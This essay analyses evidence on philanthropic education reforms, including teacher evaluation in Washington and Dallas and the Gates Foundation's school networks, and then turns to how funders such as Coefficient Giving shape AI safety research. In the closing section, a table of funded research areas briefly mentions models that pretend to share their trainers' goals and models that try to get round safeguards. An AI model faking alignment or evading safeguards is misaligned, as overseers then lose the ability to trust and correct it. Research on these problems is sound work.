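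### The national results

States started in different years, so Bleiberg and his colleagues could estimate the effect by comparing changes in scores in states that had begun with changes in states that had not yet begun or never did (California, Iowa, Montana, Nebraska, Vermont and Wyoming). They used average scores for grades 3 to 8 in nearly every American school district from 2009 to 2018, and census surveys to measure high school graduation and college enrolment.

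The estimated effect was −0.008 SD in mathematics and −0.010 SD in English. Neither differs significantly from zero. The mathematics estimate has a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of 0.0115, so the top of the 95 percent confidence interval is

−0.008 + (1.96 × 0.0115) = 0.015 SD.

The published version, by Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2025), has a slightly higher limit, ruling out gains as small as 0.017 SD in test scores and 1.2 percentage points in graduation or college enrolment. In mathematics, 0.017 SD is about six days of learning in a 180-day school year.

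These limits describe an average over all the years after a reform began. The estimates for single years are less precise, and the working paper's fifth-year estimate rules out only gains above 0.04 SD, so a small benefit that took years to build up is still possible. But the result was the same on a national test with no consequences for schools, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for 19 other education policies.

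States with stricter laws did little better. The researchers counted how many of ten recommended features each state required, such as annual evaluations or bonuses for high ratings. The 20 states with seven or more features showed no gain over states without a reform. The most favourable result came from the 16 states that put the most emphasis on reliable measurement, for example by requiring several observations. Their scores rose by 0.04 SD more in mathematics and 0.05 SD more in English than those of other reforming states. But their advantage over states with no reform was only about half as large, and the researchers made enough comparisons for one or two to look good by chance.

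Meanwhile, teachers became less satisfied with their jobs and felt less secure in them, and their pay did not rise to compensate. An earlier national study cited by Bleiberg and colleagues found that the reforms also reduced the number of people training to teach, although more of the new teachers had attended selective colleges.

The reforms may have worked in some states, even if the average doesn't show it. Bleiberg told The Hechinger Report that "there are some places where it did work well", and the Report's account of an early version of the study describes about six states with good results and another six where scores fell. Results would vary somewhat between states even if the reforms had no effect anywhere.

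In 2018 the National Council on Teacher Quality, an advocacy group, named two states and four districts as models: Tennessee, New Mexico, Dallas, Denver, Newark and Washington. Bleiberg and colleagues estimated gains of 0.09 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in English for these places. But the council had chosen them partly because their scores had risen, so testing whether scores rose there is close to circular. The council also discloses that the superintendent behind the Dallas reform used to sit on its board. Separate studies of Washington and Dallas are more convincing.

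### Washington: a threat that teachers came to believe

A 2007 law gave Washington's mayor, Adrian Fenty, control of the city's schools. Two years later his chancellor, Michelle Rhee, introduced a rating system called IMPACT, which gave each teacher a score from 100 to 400. Classroom observation made up 75 percent of the score for most teachers, while value-added made up half for the minority who taught tested grades and subjects. Teachers typically had five observations a year, three by a school administrator and two by a "master educator" from outside the school.

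| Score, 2009–10 to 2011–12 | Rating | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 175 | Ineffective | Immediate dismissal |
| 175–249 | Minimally effective | Dismissal unless the next rating is higher |
| 250–349 | Effective | None |
| 350 or more | Highly effective | Bonus of up to $25,000; a permanent raise after two years in a row |

The permanent raise could reach $27,000 a year. It was worth about $185,000 over 15 years to a new teacher in a high-poverty school.

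In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, Dee and Wyckoff (2013) used a regression discontinuity design, comparing teachers who scored just above and just below a cutoff. A teacher with 249 points is probably about as good as one with 250, but only the first risks losing the job. If their later careers differ, the threat of dismissal is the likely cause.

Teachers just below the 250-point cutoff were 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily, from a base of about 20 percent. Those who stayed scored 12.6 points (0.27 SD) higher the next year than they would have without the threat. This SD measures the spread of scores among teachers, so it is not comparable with SDs for student tests. At the 350-point cutoff, the prospect of a permanent raise increased the next year's score by 10.9 points, but this estimate is smaller and not statistically significant when the comparison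 includes only teachers very close to the cutoff.

The threat of dismissal had no clear effect in IMPACT's first year. It began to work in the second, around the summer of 2011, when the district first dismissed teachers for two low ratings in a row. By then Fenty had lost re-election and Rhee had left. Teachers who had expected IMPACT to end with Fenty and Rhee's departure had reason to take it seriously.

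The federal What Works Clearinghouse (2014) declined to endorse the 2013 paper's results because the paper lacked information needed to check whether teachers on either side of the cutoffs were alike. Dee, James and Wyckoff later reported such checks for newer groups of teachers and found nearly the same effects. A low rating raised departures by about 11 points and the scores of those who stayed by about 12, though the second estimate was less certain.

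They also studied a milder threat. In 2012 the district split the "effective" category, called the lower half "developing", and gave these teachers two years to improve. More of them left, apparently because of the deadline, but those who stayed did not improve.

Neither study estimates IMPACT's effect on the district as a whole, because it started in every school at once. The best evidence on students comes from teacher departures. Education Next's *D.C.'s high-stakes teacher evaluations raise teacher quality, student achievement* reports that when low-rated teachers left and the district replaced them, reading scores rose by 0.14 standard deviations. When a highly effective teacher left, students lost at least two months of learning in reading, according to Education Week (2019).

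The gain from replacing teachers depends on who applies. James Wyckoff told Education Week that Washington's applicants were "on average, pretty good", and that this "probably doesn't exist everywhere". Even in Washington, new teachers' advantage over departing ones did not last. New teachers averaged 281 points and departing ones 271 in the early years, but 294 and 296 after 2012. Once the district had removed many of its weakest teachers, it had less to gain from further turnover.

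IMPACT is now in its 17th year, and its effects have been uneven. In *Learning from teacher evaluations that work*, Blazar (2025) reports that in IMPACT's first years the district immediately dismissed nearly 4 percent of black teachers in their first four years on the job, compared with 1 percent of white ones. Under threat of dismissal, white novices improved the most and black novices did not improve. The district later limited permanent raises to high-poverty schools, which made the rewards more equal, and reduced the weight of value-added after teachers complained. The union helped design IMPACT but later sued over ratings and dismissals.

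### Dallas: paying by rating

Dallas relied on pay instead of dismissal. Superintendent Mike Miles introduced a new evaluation system for principals in 2013 and one for teachers in 2015. The teacher system replaced a salary scale based on experience and degrees with one based on observations, student achievement and student surveys. *Incentives Matter in Schools* (Hanushek and Rivkin, 2026) lists the salaries and the share of teachers the district intended to place at each level.

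| Level | Average salary, 2015 | Target share of teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory | $45,000 | 3% |
| Progressing I–II | $49,000–$51,000 | 37% |
| Proficient I | $54,000 | 40% |
| Proficient II–III | $59,000–$65,000 | 18% |
| Exemplary I–II | $74,000–$82,000 | 2% |
| Master | $90,000 | 0% |

Because the shares were fixed, the cutoffs rose if principals across the district scored everyone more generously. This addressed the problem that had undermined the Intensive Partnerships' ratings. Principals also lost points in their own evaluations if their ratings of teachers did not match student progress. To protect existing staff, the district promised that nobody's salary would fall below its 2014–15 level.

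Hanushek, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect using synthetic control, with other high-poverty Texas schools as the comparison. In *The Effects of Comprehensive Educator Evaluation and Pay Reform on Achievement*, they report large gains in mathematics that grew over time, but no clear improvement in reading. By 2019, the fifth year, the gain in mathematics was about 0.1 SD, more than twice the largest fifth-year gain consistent with the national data for the average state.

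The estimates have shrunk since the study first circulated. The draft by Hanushek, Luo and colleagues (2023) put the gain at about 0.2 SD in mathematics and a significant 0.1 SD or so in reading. By 2025, the estimates in Education Next's *The Power of Performance Pay* were 0.16 SD in mathematics and 0.06 SD in reading. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of comparison schools. The gain for 2019 is 0.1 SD compared with all high-poverty schools but 0.18 SD compared with those in the ten largest high-poverty districts. Urban districts are arguably the better match, but there are few of them.

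The explanation for the gain changed even more. The draft attributed only about 15 percent of the gain to changes in who was teaching, while the published study attributes more than half. A district that copies Dallas can get its existing teachers to work differently without harming other districts. But if it improves by attracting better teachers, some may come from other districts, whose students then lose. Nobody has measured how much of the Dallas gain was offset by such losses.

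### When Dallas stopped paying

Dallas also used its ratings to staff its worst schools. In 2016 a programme called Accelerating Campus Excellence (ACE) offered teachers $6,000 to $10,000 a year, depending on their rating, to work in four of the lowest-performing elementary schools. The district replaced all the principals and about 80 percent of the teachers. Highly rated teachers moved to these schools, whereas Hillsborough had found teachers reluctant to make such moves even when it offered cash.

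Hanushek and Rivkin compared the four schools with the next-lowest performers in the district. Over three years, scores rose by around 0.5 SD in mathematics and 0.35 SD in reading, bringing the schools to about the district average. These effects are very large for education research. The schools also got more teaching time and a better after-school programme, but salaries made up 85 percent of the cost.

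Because the first schools had done so well, the district withdrew most of the stipends in 2019. Almost half of the more effective teachers left, mostly for other schools in Dallas, compared with only 10 percent of the lower-rated ones, and scores fell substantially. Children who had spent at least two years in the programme kept an advantage in mathematics in middle school, but the schools still could not keep strong teachers on ordinary pay. The programme had also drawn good teachers from other Dallas schools, so the district as a whole gained less than these four schools did.

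### What Washington and Dallas did differently

| | Typical reforming state | Washington | Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ratings | Under 1% of teachers unsatisfactory | 15% below "effective" in 2011–12 | 40% below "proficient", by design |
| Dismissals for poor ratings | Rare | 3.8% of teachers a year at first | No automatic dismissal |
| Reward for high ratings | Often a few hundred dollars to $1,000 | Up to $25,000, plus a raise | Top salary twice the lowest |
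| Check on generous ratings | Usually none beyond the principal | Observers from outside the school | Fixed shares; penalties for principals |

In both Washington and Dallas, the system also continued after its founder left. Miles left Dallas in 2015, just as the new pay scale was starting, and his successors kept it. But in many states, governors and legislators who had backed the reforms were replaced by people who had not, and teachers' unions challenged the new systems in more than a dozen states.

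Two successes are too few to tell which of these differences mattered. Large bonuses alone are probably not enough. An experiment in Nashville offered mathematics teachers up to $15,000 for raising scores and found no effect on their students. Those teachers were already in their jobs and knew the bonuses were temporary. Washington and Dallas offered lasting rewards, which can also influence who takes a job and who leaves. These changes in staff produced most of the gain in Dallas and some of the gain in Washington.

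The results support part of the Gates Foundation's theory of change. A school system can rate teachers well enough to act on the ratings, and acting on them can benefit students, at least in mathematics. The evidence is weaker for the foundation's hope that ratings would guide training and so improve teachers who were under no pressure.

Funders can supply some of what made the difference, mainly money. Four foundations promised $64.5 million towards Washington's 2010 teachers' contract, including its performance pay. The Washington Times (2010) lists $25 million from the Walton Family Foundation, $19.5 million from the Robertson Foundation and $10 million each from the Broad and Arnold foundations. Education Week reported that the foundations made continued funding conditional on stable leadership and higher test scores, so the money was at risk if Rhee left. But the foundations could not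 ensure stable leadership themselves, nor could they give another city control of its schools, a good supply of applicants or officials willing to dismiss teachers year after year. The ACE schools also showed that paying for salaries works only while the funding continues.

A funder could still look for places that already have these conditions and help them go further. That would have reached far fewer students than a national policy, but it would have tested the idea where it could work. Instead, by 2013, dozens of states had committed to systems that few of them would enforce. Dee, James and Wyckoff describe a growing public belief that teacher evaluation was a costly failure, even though several cities had evidence that it worked. Turning an idea into policy before anyone knows what it needs to succeed can lead to poor implementations that discredit the good ones.

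Texas is now spreading the Dallas model. In 2019 the legislature, impressed by early results, created grants for districts that rate teachers partly on student achievement and send effective ones where they are most needed. The programme is voluntary and requires more of districts than Race to the Top did. By 2025 more than half the state's districts had applied, and Hanushek and Rivkin were still awaiting an evaluation of its effects.

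## Why the programmes failed: the explanations compared

Teacher ratings helped students in Washington and Dallas but had no measurable effect in the average state. Small high schools raised graduation rates in New York but disappointed in Denver. An explanation for the failures therefore also has to account for the places where the same ideas worked.

The table includes a newer case, the Gates Foundation's Networks for School Improvement, which gave schools more choice of method than the foundation's earlier programmes.

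| Programme | Who chose the goal, method and people | Evidence beforehand | Scale before good results | Share of schools' budgets | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Challenge | Donor set broad aims; local groups chose methods and people | A few admired schools | 18 projects, with over 200 schools in Chicago alone | 1.2% in Chicago elementary schools at the peak | No effect in Chicago or Los Angeles; most other sites hard to judge |
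| Gates conversions | Foundation chose the goal and small size; schools and districts chose the rest | Very little on dividing existing schools | Nearly 700 existing schools | No figure; about $650,000 per school in total | No gain in test scores |
| New York start-ups | Foundations and city chose small size; founders designed the schools | Mixed studies of school size | Over 200 schools | Private money added about 5% | Graduation up 9.5 points |
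| Intensive Partnerships | Foundation set the goal and outline; sites built the ratings | Strong on differences between teachers, weak on using ratings | Seven school systems | 1.5–6.5%, with 40% of it from the foundation | No general gain |
| State evaluation laws | Federal government promoted them; states wrote them; districts applied them | Much the same | Dozens of states | No figure | Average effect near zero |
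| Washington and Dallas | District leaders chose nearly everything | Much the same | Whole districts | No figure | Weak teachers improved or left in Washington; mathematics gains in Dallas |
| Networks for School Improvement | Foundation set the goal and process; intermediaries and schools chose what to change | Mostly case studies | Nearly 800 schools | Probably under 1% | Some gains, but none in college enrolment |

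With seven cases and about as many explanations, nobody can isolate a single cause. But the successful programmes in the table expanded just as early as the failed ones, which weakens the popular suspicion that programmes failed because their backers expanded them before testing them. Early expansion did make the failures more expensive.

### Networks for School Improvement

When the final evaluation of the Intensive Partnerships appeared in June 2018, Allan Golston said the foundation would now help networks of schools find "locally driven solutions" (Bach 2018). The foundation later gave more than $300 million to intermediary organisations, which formed 34 networks of about 20 secondary schools each.

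The Gates Foundation kept control of the goal. Its *Networks for School Improvement* (2018) defined a network as a group of schools working to get more Black, Latino and low-income students through high school and into college. It also specified a process called continuous improvement. A team of teachers and administrators in each school would look for the cause of a problem, set a measurable aim and test a change on a small scale. The team would then use the results to decide whether to keep, alter or drop the change.

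Intermediaries and schools chose the changes. One team rewarded students for using their phones less, hoping they would attend more and fail fewer courses. Schools in another network gave a free food-truck meal to every student who applied for federal college aid, according to AIR's *School-Level Implementation of Continuous Improvement* (2026).

The foundation paid RAND to study the intermediaries, AIR to study what schools did, and the research firm Mathematica to estimate the effects on students. *Evaluation of the Networks for School Improvement (NSI) Initiative* (Musaddiq, Seifert and Schlosser, 2026) compared students in the networks with similar students elsewhere, through each school's fourth year.

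| Focus of the network | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth grade | Mathematics scores, from the 37th to the 40th percentile | English scores, attendance, suspensions |
| Ninth grade | Grade averages, by 0.11 on a 4-point scale; course pass rates, by 3 to 4 points | Suspensions |
| Readiness for college, grades 11 and 12 | None of the outcomes the foundation prioritised | Grades, advanced courses, test scores, graduation, college enrolment |
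| College applications | Completed federal aid forms, by 3 to 5 points | College enrolment |

Assuming a normal distribution, the eighth-grade gain is about 0.08 SD, close to the gain in Dallas. The ninth-grade result is harder to interpret because the schools' own teachers awarded the marks, and more generous marking would raise both averages and pass rates. Even so, students who pass their courses are closer to a diploma. But the key findings include no graduation or college results for students in the eighth- and ninth-grade networks, so nobody can yet tell whether their gains lasted.

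The programme was cheap, at about $75,000 per school per year if the money reached 800 schools over five years. That is a little more than American schools spend on four pupils. After the grants ended, nearly half the schools told AIR that they had kept their teams and were still using the approach.

### Too much direction from the top

The conversion of Manual High School in Denver into three new schools is the best example of harm from central control. The foundation's deadline and its rule that the schools be autonomous made it harder for local staff to correct problems they could see.

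Chicago's Annenberg project is the clearest counterexample. Local reformers wrote the plan, each network chose its own method, and the schools improved no faster than others. Washington and Dallas also count against the explanation, because their reforms were very top-down and had some of the better results. Leaders there imposed new ratings on every teacher in the district. Unlike a foundation, however, these leaders ran the schools, so they could dismiss teachers, change the pay scale, or revise a rule that was causing trouble. Washington, for example, gave test scores less weight after teachers complained.

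Schneider and Menefee-Libey make a related criticism, that reformers ignore local circumstances because they want plans that suit every school. This applies more to the state laws than to Annenberg, whose sites had little in common. Letting schools choose their own methods also creates work. RAND found that some intermediaries in the newer networks began to supply schools with ideas already supported by evidence, so that each team didn't have to invent its own. Philadelphia's teachers had asked for something similar in the 1990s, when their district gave them standards but no curriculum.

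These cases suggest that funders can reasonably specify a method if it has worked elsewhere and schools can still change it. A fixed method is riskier when it is untested, as the conversions were.

### Too little money for the system's size

The Gates Foundation is the largest private funder of American school reform. Stacey Childress, a former employee, told Horn in *Concerning Trends in Philanthropy for Education Reform* that the foundation has spent $300 million to $350 million a year on schools, while public spending on them has grown from about $600 billion to $800 billion. The foundation's spending is therefore about 0.05 percent of public spending.

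Foundations can improve schools even though they supply a small share of the money. Private partners and start-up grants gave New York's small schools only about $3,000 per student, roughly 5 percent of what the city spent on the same students over five years. The foundation's money helped change how the city used its own much larger budget.

The amount that reaches each school matters more. Chicago fits the explanation well here, since each school got about two days of outside help a week. The founders had planned for only about 100 schools. Ken Rolling, the project's director, told The Chicago Reporter that 100 would have been "much more manageable", but "the dam was open that first summer" and nobody wanted to turn networks away. Keeping to 100 schools would have roughly doubled the average grant, to about 2.5 percent of a school's budget at the peak. That might still have been too little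 to change how a whole school taught.

The Intensive Partnerships are the main evidence against the explanation that the programmes failed for lack of money. They spent $800 to $3,500 per pupil over the life of the programme, according to Matthew Kraft in Education Next's *What Have We Learned from the Gates-Funded Teacher Evaluation Reforms?*. The newer networks spent far less and achieved more.

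The Annenberg Challenge's final report concluded that philanthropy is "no substitute for adequate, equitable, and reliable funding" (as noted in Education Week, 2002). This applies best to keeping gains that a school has already made. In Dallas, four of the worst schools improved greatly while the district paid good teachers extra to work there, then fell back when the district withdrew most of the money.

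### The wrong lever

A programme can also fail because the thing it changes has little influence on learning. This explains much of what happened in the conversions and the Intensive Partnerships. Reducing school size did not by itself make lessons more demanding, and teachers could not tell from their ratings how to improve.

But small schools and teacher ratings both worked elsewhere. In New York, founders competed for the right to open small schools, and an office in the school system supported the schools. Washington and Dallas acted on their teacher ratings year after year. A reform that works only under certain conditions is a poor choice for a national programme but may be a good one for a city that meets those conditions.

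Schneider and Menefee-Libey are probably right that poverty and inequality outside school influence achievement more than anything reformers changed. But poverty cannot explain why some programmes failed and others succeeded, because the successful ones also served poor students.

A more useful version of the argument is that a programme affects fewer of its students at each step between what it changes directly and its final goal, because other obstacles stand in the way. The newer networks got more students to fill in aid forms but did not get more of them into college. New York's small schools raised college enrolment far more than degree completion, and did not raise earnings.

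Some of these later effects may exist but be too small to detect. Suppose a network gets four more students in every hundred to complete the form, and one of those four goes to college as a result. Enrolment would rise by one percentage point, which an evaluation could easily miss and which would be far less than the foundation had hoped for.

### Rival reforms and resistance

In almost every city, other changes interfered. Tom Corcoran, who led Philadelphia's research team, told Education Week in 1997 that it was "virtually impossible" to separate the Annenberg project's problems from the life of the district. The teachers' union bitterly opposed what it saw as more bureaucracy, and the district was heading for a confrontation with the state over its budget. In Chicago, the threat of probation led some schools to set aside their outside partner's work and prepare for tests.

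These pressures explain why plans stalled, but they explain flat results less well, because the comparison schools usually faced them too. They matter more where they interfered with the programme itself, as they did in Chicago. The project there might have achieved more under a less demanding administration.

The charter networks in the Intensive Partnerships had fewer of these obstacles, but they did no better overall than the districts. A reform can also survive resistance. Washington's union took the district to court over ratings and dismissals, and the system is still running.

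American schools always have several reforms under way, so a plan that needs six years without other reforms is badly suited to them.

### Too little time

Many Los Angeles schools had Annenberg funding for about three years, and the evaluators of the Gates small schools stopped work before most start-up schools could show how their graduates had done. Short grants are common. Childress said she had raised $550 million at NewSchools Venture Fund, a non-profit that passes donors' money on to schools and education start-ups. Of that, $350 million came in grants of three years or less.

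The newer networks offer the best evidence that time matters. *Evaluation of the Networks for School Improvement Initiative*, the 2024 interim report by Musaddiq, Williams and Robles, explained that the foundation expected the full effect only after three years. A conference paper with the same title reports that the eighth-grade networks had no effect after two years. By the fourth year they had raised mathematics scores.

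This pattern is more persuasive than the upward trend RAND saw in the Intensive Partnerships in 2016, because the expected date of the gain was on record before the fourth-year results came in. But COVID-19 disrupted the schools' second year, so the gain may have come from teams finally being able to meet rather than from the method needing four years.

Other cases count against the explanation. Chicago's Annenberg schools had no advantage after five years, and the Intensive Partnerships had none after six. The networks that worked on college readiness had found no gains by year four. In New York, by contrast, the first class that researchers followed already showed gains. Waiting longer is reasonable when a programme's supporters can say what results to expect and by when.

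### Ratings that lost their meaning

Measures tend to become less accurate once people's jobs depend on them, a pattern often called Campbell's law after the psychologist Donald Campbell. In Philadelphia, where the district rewarded and penalised schools partly for their test results, test preparation probably produced much of the gain in scores. In the Intensive Partnerships, observers rated teachers more generously over time, until they rated almost every teacher effective.

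Fear of dismissals only partly explains the high ratings. Kraft had expected ratings to become more accurate as observers gained experience, and was surprised when they kept rising. He points out that principals wanted to help their teachers and recognise effort. On a scale with four or five categories, an extra point for slight improvement can move a teacher into a higher category, and after a few years of this nobody is left in the lowest one.

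This explains why the sites had so few low-rated teachers to coach or replace, but it cannot explain the failure of the Los Angeles project or the conversions, where nobody's job depended on the programme's measures. The decline is also not inevitable. Washington attached bigger consequences to its ratings than the Intensive Partnerships did, and its ratings were still informative, since students' reading scores rose when the district replaced low-rated teachers. Washington and Dallas both had checks on overly generous ratings.

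### "It was never properly implemented"

Supporters of a failed programme often say that nobody carried it out properly, and Stecher and colleagues thought this might partly explain why the Intensive Partnerships failed.

Blaming poor implementation is fair if someone checked what people did and found the planned practice missing. The defence is stronger if the full version has worked elsewhere with ordinary staff. Small high schools meet both conditions, because many of those created by dividing large schools never became the kind of school the foundation had in mind, and New York later opened a hundred that did. Dividing large schools does not meet the second condition, since nobody has shown that it reliably works even when staff do it well.

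The explanation for why teacher ratings failed depends on how they were used. Washington and Dallas showed that a district can tie ratings to jobs and pay and get results. None of the seven sites showed the same for the plan to match each teacher's training to the weaknesses in their ratings.

In his essay, Kraft calls the initiative "a truer test of the reforms themselves" because the foundation chose committed sites and gave them unprecedented support. He also calls the small bonuses a lost opportunity and thinks researchers would have learned more from a complete redesign of salaries. These claims are compatible because the initiative was a good test of whether willing districts could carry out this package, but not of whether large differences in pay would improve teaching. Dallas later came closer to testing the effect of large pay differences.

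Even when the defence is right, it should make a funder less willing to try the same plan again. Suppose that a funder gives the theory an even chance of being correct, and starts with no idea whether a site can carry out the plan. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula for such cases, estimates the chance that the next site will manage it:

chance = (sites that managed it + 1) ÷ (sites that tried + 2)

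| | Chance that a site carries out the plan | Chance that the theory is right | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any site tries | 1/2 = 50% | 50% | 25% |
| After seven sites try and none manages it | 1/9 = 11% | 50% | 6% |

The theory is as plausible as it was before the failures, because nobody has tested it. But the plan's chance of helping students at the next site has fallen by about three-quarters. The true fall may be smaller, because the seven sites shared a funder and an outline, so they were not independent attempts. A funder who believes the defence should change the plan until ordinary schools can carry it out.

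If supporters who blame poor implementation count every success as good implementation and every failure as bad, nothing could show that the theory is wrong. In *Networks for School Improvement Initiative*, a review of its newer networks, the Gates Foundation wrote that the approach's impact "depends on how well it's implemented". In this case, at least, there is independent evidence of implementation, because AIR collected documents from more than 600 schools to find out what their teams had done.

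In the fifth year of the grants, about 72 percent of schools in the average network had started at least one test of a change. Schools that started any tests began about 3.8 a year and finished about 2.4. These figures varied considerably with the network's focus.

| Focus of the network | Schools that started at least one test | Effect on students |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth grade | 72% | Higher mathematics scores |
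| Ninth grade | 74% | Better grades and pass rates |
| Readiness for college | 91% | None on the priority outcomes |
| College applications | 55% | More aid forms |

The networks whose schools used the prescribed process most often had no effect, while those whose schools used it least did have an effect. AIR warns that schools may have run tests without recording them, and getting students ready for college is surely harder than getting them to submit a form. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that the weaker networks only needed to follow the process more faithfully.

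Comparisons between individual schools look better for the foundation. RAND reports that schools with meaningful gains were more likely to have set a specific aim, explained how a change in practice should help, and adopted a change at the end of a test. But teams were supposed to adopt a change when their data suggested it had worked, so adoption is partly a sign of success.

The same schools also had more stable teams and more supportive principals, which could have improved both the paperwork and the students' results. AIR's *Evaluation of the Networks for School Improvement (NSI) Initiative* reports that schools that received more coaching carried out the process slightly less well. Interviews suggested that coaches spent more time with struggling teams, so nobody concluded that coaching does harm, and the favourable associations need the same caution.

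The Annenberg Challenge had a different problem. It had no common plan to carry out. The Fordham Institute complained in a review that the projects differed so much that it was "impossible to generalize", although Fordham's own critique had drawn general lessons from three of them. The Annenberg Foundation counted new intermediary organisations and school networks among the achievements, but the grants had paid for these directly, so every site that spent its money could claim them.

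### Critics who depend on grants

Frederick Hess, who directs education policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that funders don't spot weak plans sooner because the people who know their programmes best soften what they say. These people usually have a grant from the foundation or want one. In Education Next's *How Education Philanthropy Can Accidentally Promote Groupthink and Bandwagonism*, Hess calls the result an "amiable conspiracy of silence".

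Hess bases this partly on his own experience. A foundation that favoured school choice funded his research on how school systems in three places responded to vouchers. After two years and hundreds of interviews, he concluded that vouchers had not simply driven improvement, as the foundation's staff had hoped. The staff never threatened him or told him what to find, but he never heard from them again. He thinks critics with nothing to lose do not supply the missing feedback, because many are so hostile that foundation staff stop listening.

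However, the Gates Foundation commissioned research that found fault with its own programmes. It paid for the evaluation of the Intensive Partnerships, which the researchers published, and for the lottery studies that contradicted its negative verdict on small schools. Inside Philanthropy also mentions a 2014 Gates-funded study that found little or no relationship between the quality of instruction and value-added scores, which the foundation's strategy relied on.

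The foundation also kept hiring evaluators after they reported unfavourable findings. AIR helped to evaluate the small schools, then the Intensive Partnerships and then the newer networks, and RAND worked on the last two. This is good evidence against the strongest version of Hess's claim, that funders drop anyone who disappoints them. But it also means the same few firms have earned money from the foundation for more than two decades, and Jay Greene complained that RAND understated the bad news in 2018, which is what Hess would predict. However, Greene took his evidence from the tables in RAND's own report, so the firm had not hidden it.

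A similar concern applies to news coverage. The Gates Foundation helps fund Chalkbeat, which disclosed this in *One year in, Gates-funded networks of schools are getting off the ground*. It also helps fund The Conversation, where Schneider and Menefee-Libey first published their essay. Both outlets have still run sharp criticism of the foundation's work.

Published evaluations are only a partial answer to Hess's argument, because they appear after the money has been spent. A candid adviser is most useful before a programme starts, but the people who know most about the work are often applying to run it then. The funder also chooses the questions evaluators answer and can end an evaluation early, as the Gates Foundation did with its first small-schools evaluation.

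Experts on testing did warn publicly that tests designed to measure students' learning were a poor basis for judging teachers, but the foundation went ahead. It was free to do so because it answers to no voters or customers. Inside Philanthropy argues that society needs donors who take such risks, but adds that students, teachers and taxpayers bear much of the burden when the programmes fail. In Hillsborough County, the evaluation system cost $70 million more than its original $200 million budget, and the district often had to draw on its reserves to pay for it.

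## How funders shape AI safety research

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether people misuse it or it pursues goals that nobody gave it. They study how current systems misbehave, develop methods to monitor and correct them, and work out rules for the companies that build them.

Philanthropy for AI safety has grown very fast, mostly through one organisation. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide, puts total donations at about $9 million in 2017. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly distributes the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the guide's author used to work there.

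Coefficient Giving's public figures are a little lower. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, counting technical safety, security and field-building. The higher figure cited above for 2025 probably includes other AI grants. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

### One large funder and several smaller ones

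The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each main funder gives. Many of its figures are best guesses, and its table counts some money in more than one row.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | 8 |
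| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Five smaller funders | about 20 | at least 30 | 6 |
| Total | about 555 | about 1,780 | 109 |

By these estimates, Coefficient gave about 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will give about 56 percent in 2026. Its influence extends beyond its own grants because it also advises more than 20 other donors on AI safety.

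Coefficient Giving acknowledged this concentration of funding in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) and said that other donors could correct its blind spots. As an example, it said that technical safety research had become more useful as AI systems improved, but that Coefficient had been slow to act on this and was still catching up in 2025. Jake Mendel, who makes technical grants there, reports in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that his team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025. A research group ready to expand in 2024 had few other places to ask for a large grant.

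### The 2025 request for technical proposals

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) on technical safety had a budget of roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if enough good applications came in.

Coefficient's staff chose 21 research areas after consulting technical advisers. They acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not meant to rank what mattered most. They marked eight areas as their favourites and three as areas for which they would set a high bar.

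| Group | Areas | Starred | High bar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Testing whether safeguards hold if a model tries to get round them |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Models that pretend to share their trainers' goals |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Reading a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of very rare bad behaviour |
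| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | New plans for controlling AI far more capable than people |

Six of the eight stars went to the first two groups, where researchers mostly try to provoke bad behaviour in language models and then prevent it. Coefficient advised anyone considering more than one area to avoid those marked with daggers and preferably choose a starred one. A researcher with two equally good ideas therefore had a financial reason to pick the one the funder preferred.

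The daggers are harder to reconcile with the rest of the document. Coefficient's staff wrote that they were far from confident that any existing technique would still work on systems much more capable than people, and that the problem seemed to need fundamental research. Yet they set a high bar for new plans to solve it. They may have expected many weak proposals on a subject where good ideas are hard to tell from bad ones. But a high bar also discourages some people who might have had good ideas.

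Researchers could propose ideas that were not on the list, though listed areas had priority. They first sent a 300-word summary, and Coefficient aimed to reply within two weeks. It then invited the most promising applicants to send a full proposal and tried to decide within about two months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing time to a new research institute. Coefficient limited overheads to 10 percent of direct costs but would consider paying a university through a gift if that helped the university meet the limit.

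Coefficient seems to have found plenty to fund in 2025, judging by the technical team's total for that year. But the total also includes renewals and new organisations, so it does not show how much went to the listed areas or whether the starred ones got the most.

Mendel's own best example, which is not on the list, began when the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing in one experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start something ambitious in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. They founded Theorem, now a start-up with private investors, and told Mendel they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

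### Recruiting founders

Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better proposals rather than choosing among those that arrive. Coefficient also recruits founders for projects its staff have planned to fill gaps in the field. The founders can then reshape the plans, as the head of Coefficient's AI governance team explains in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*.

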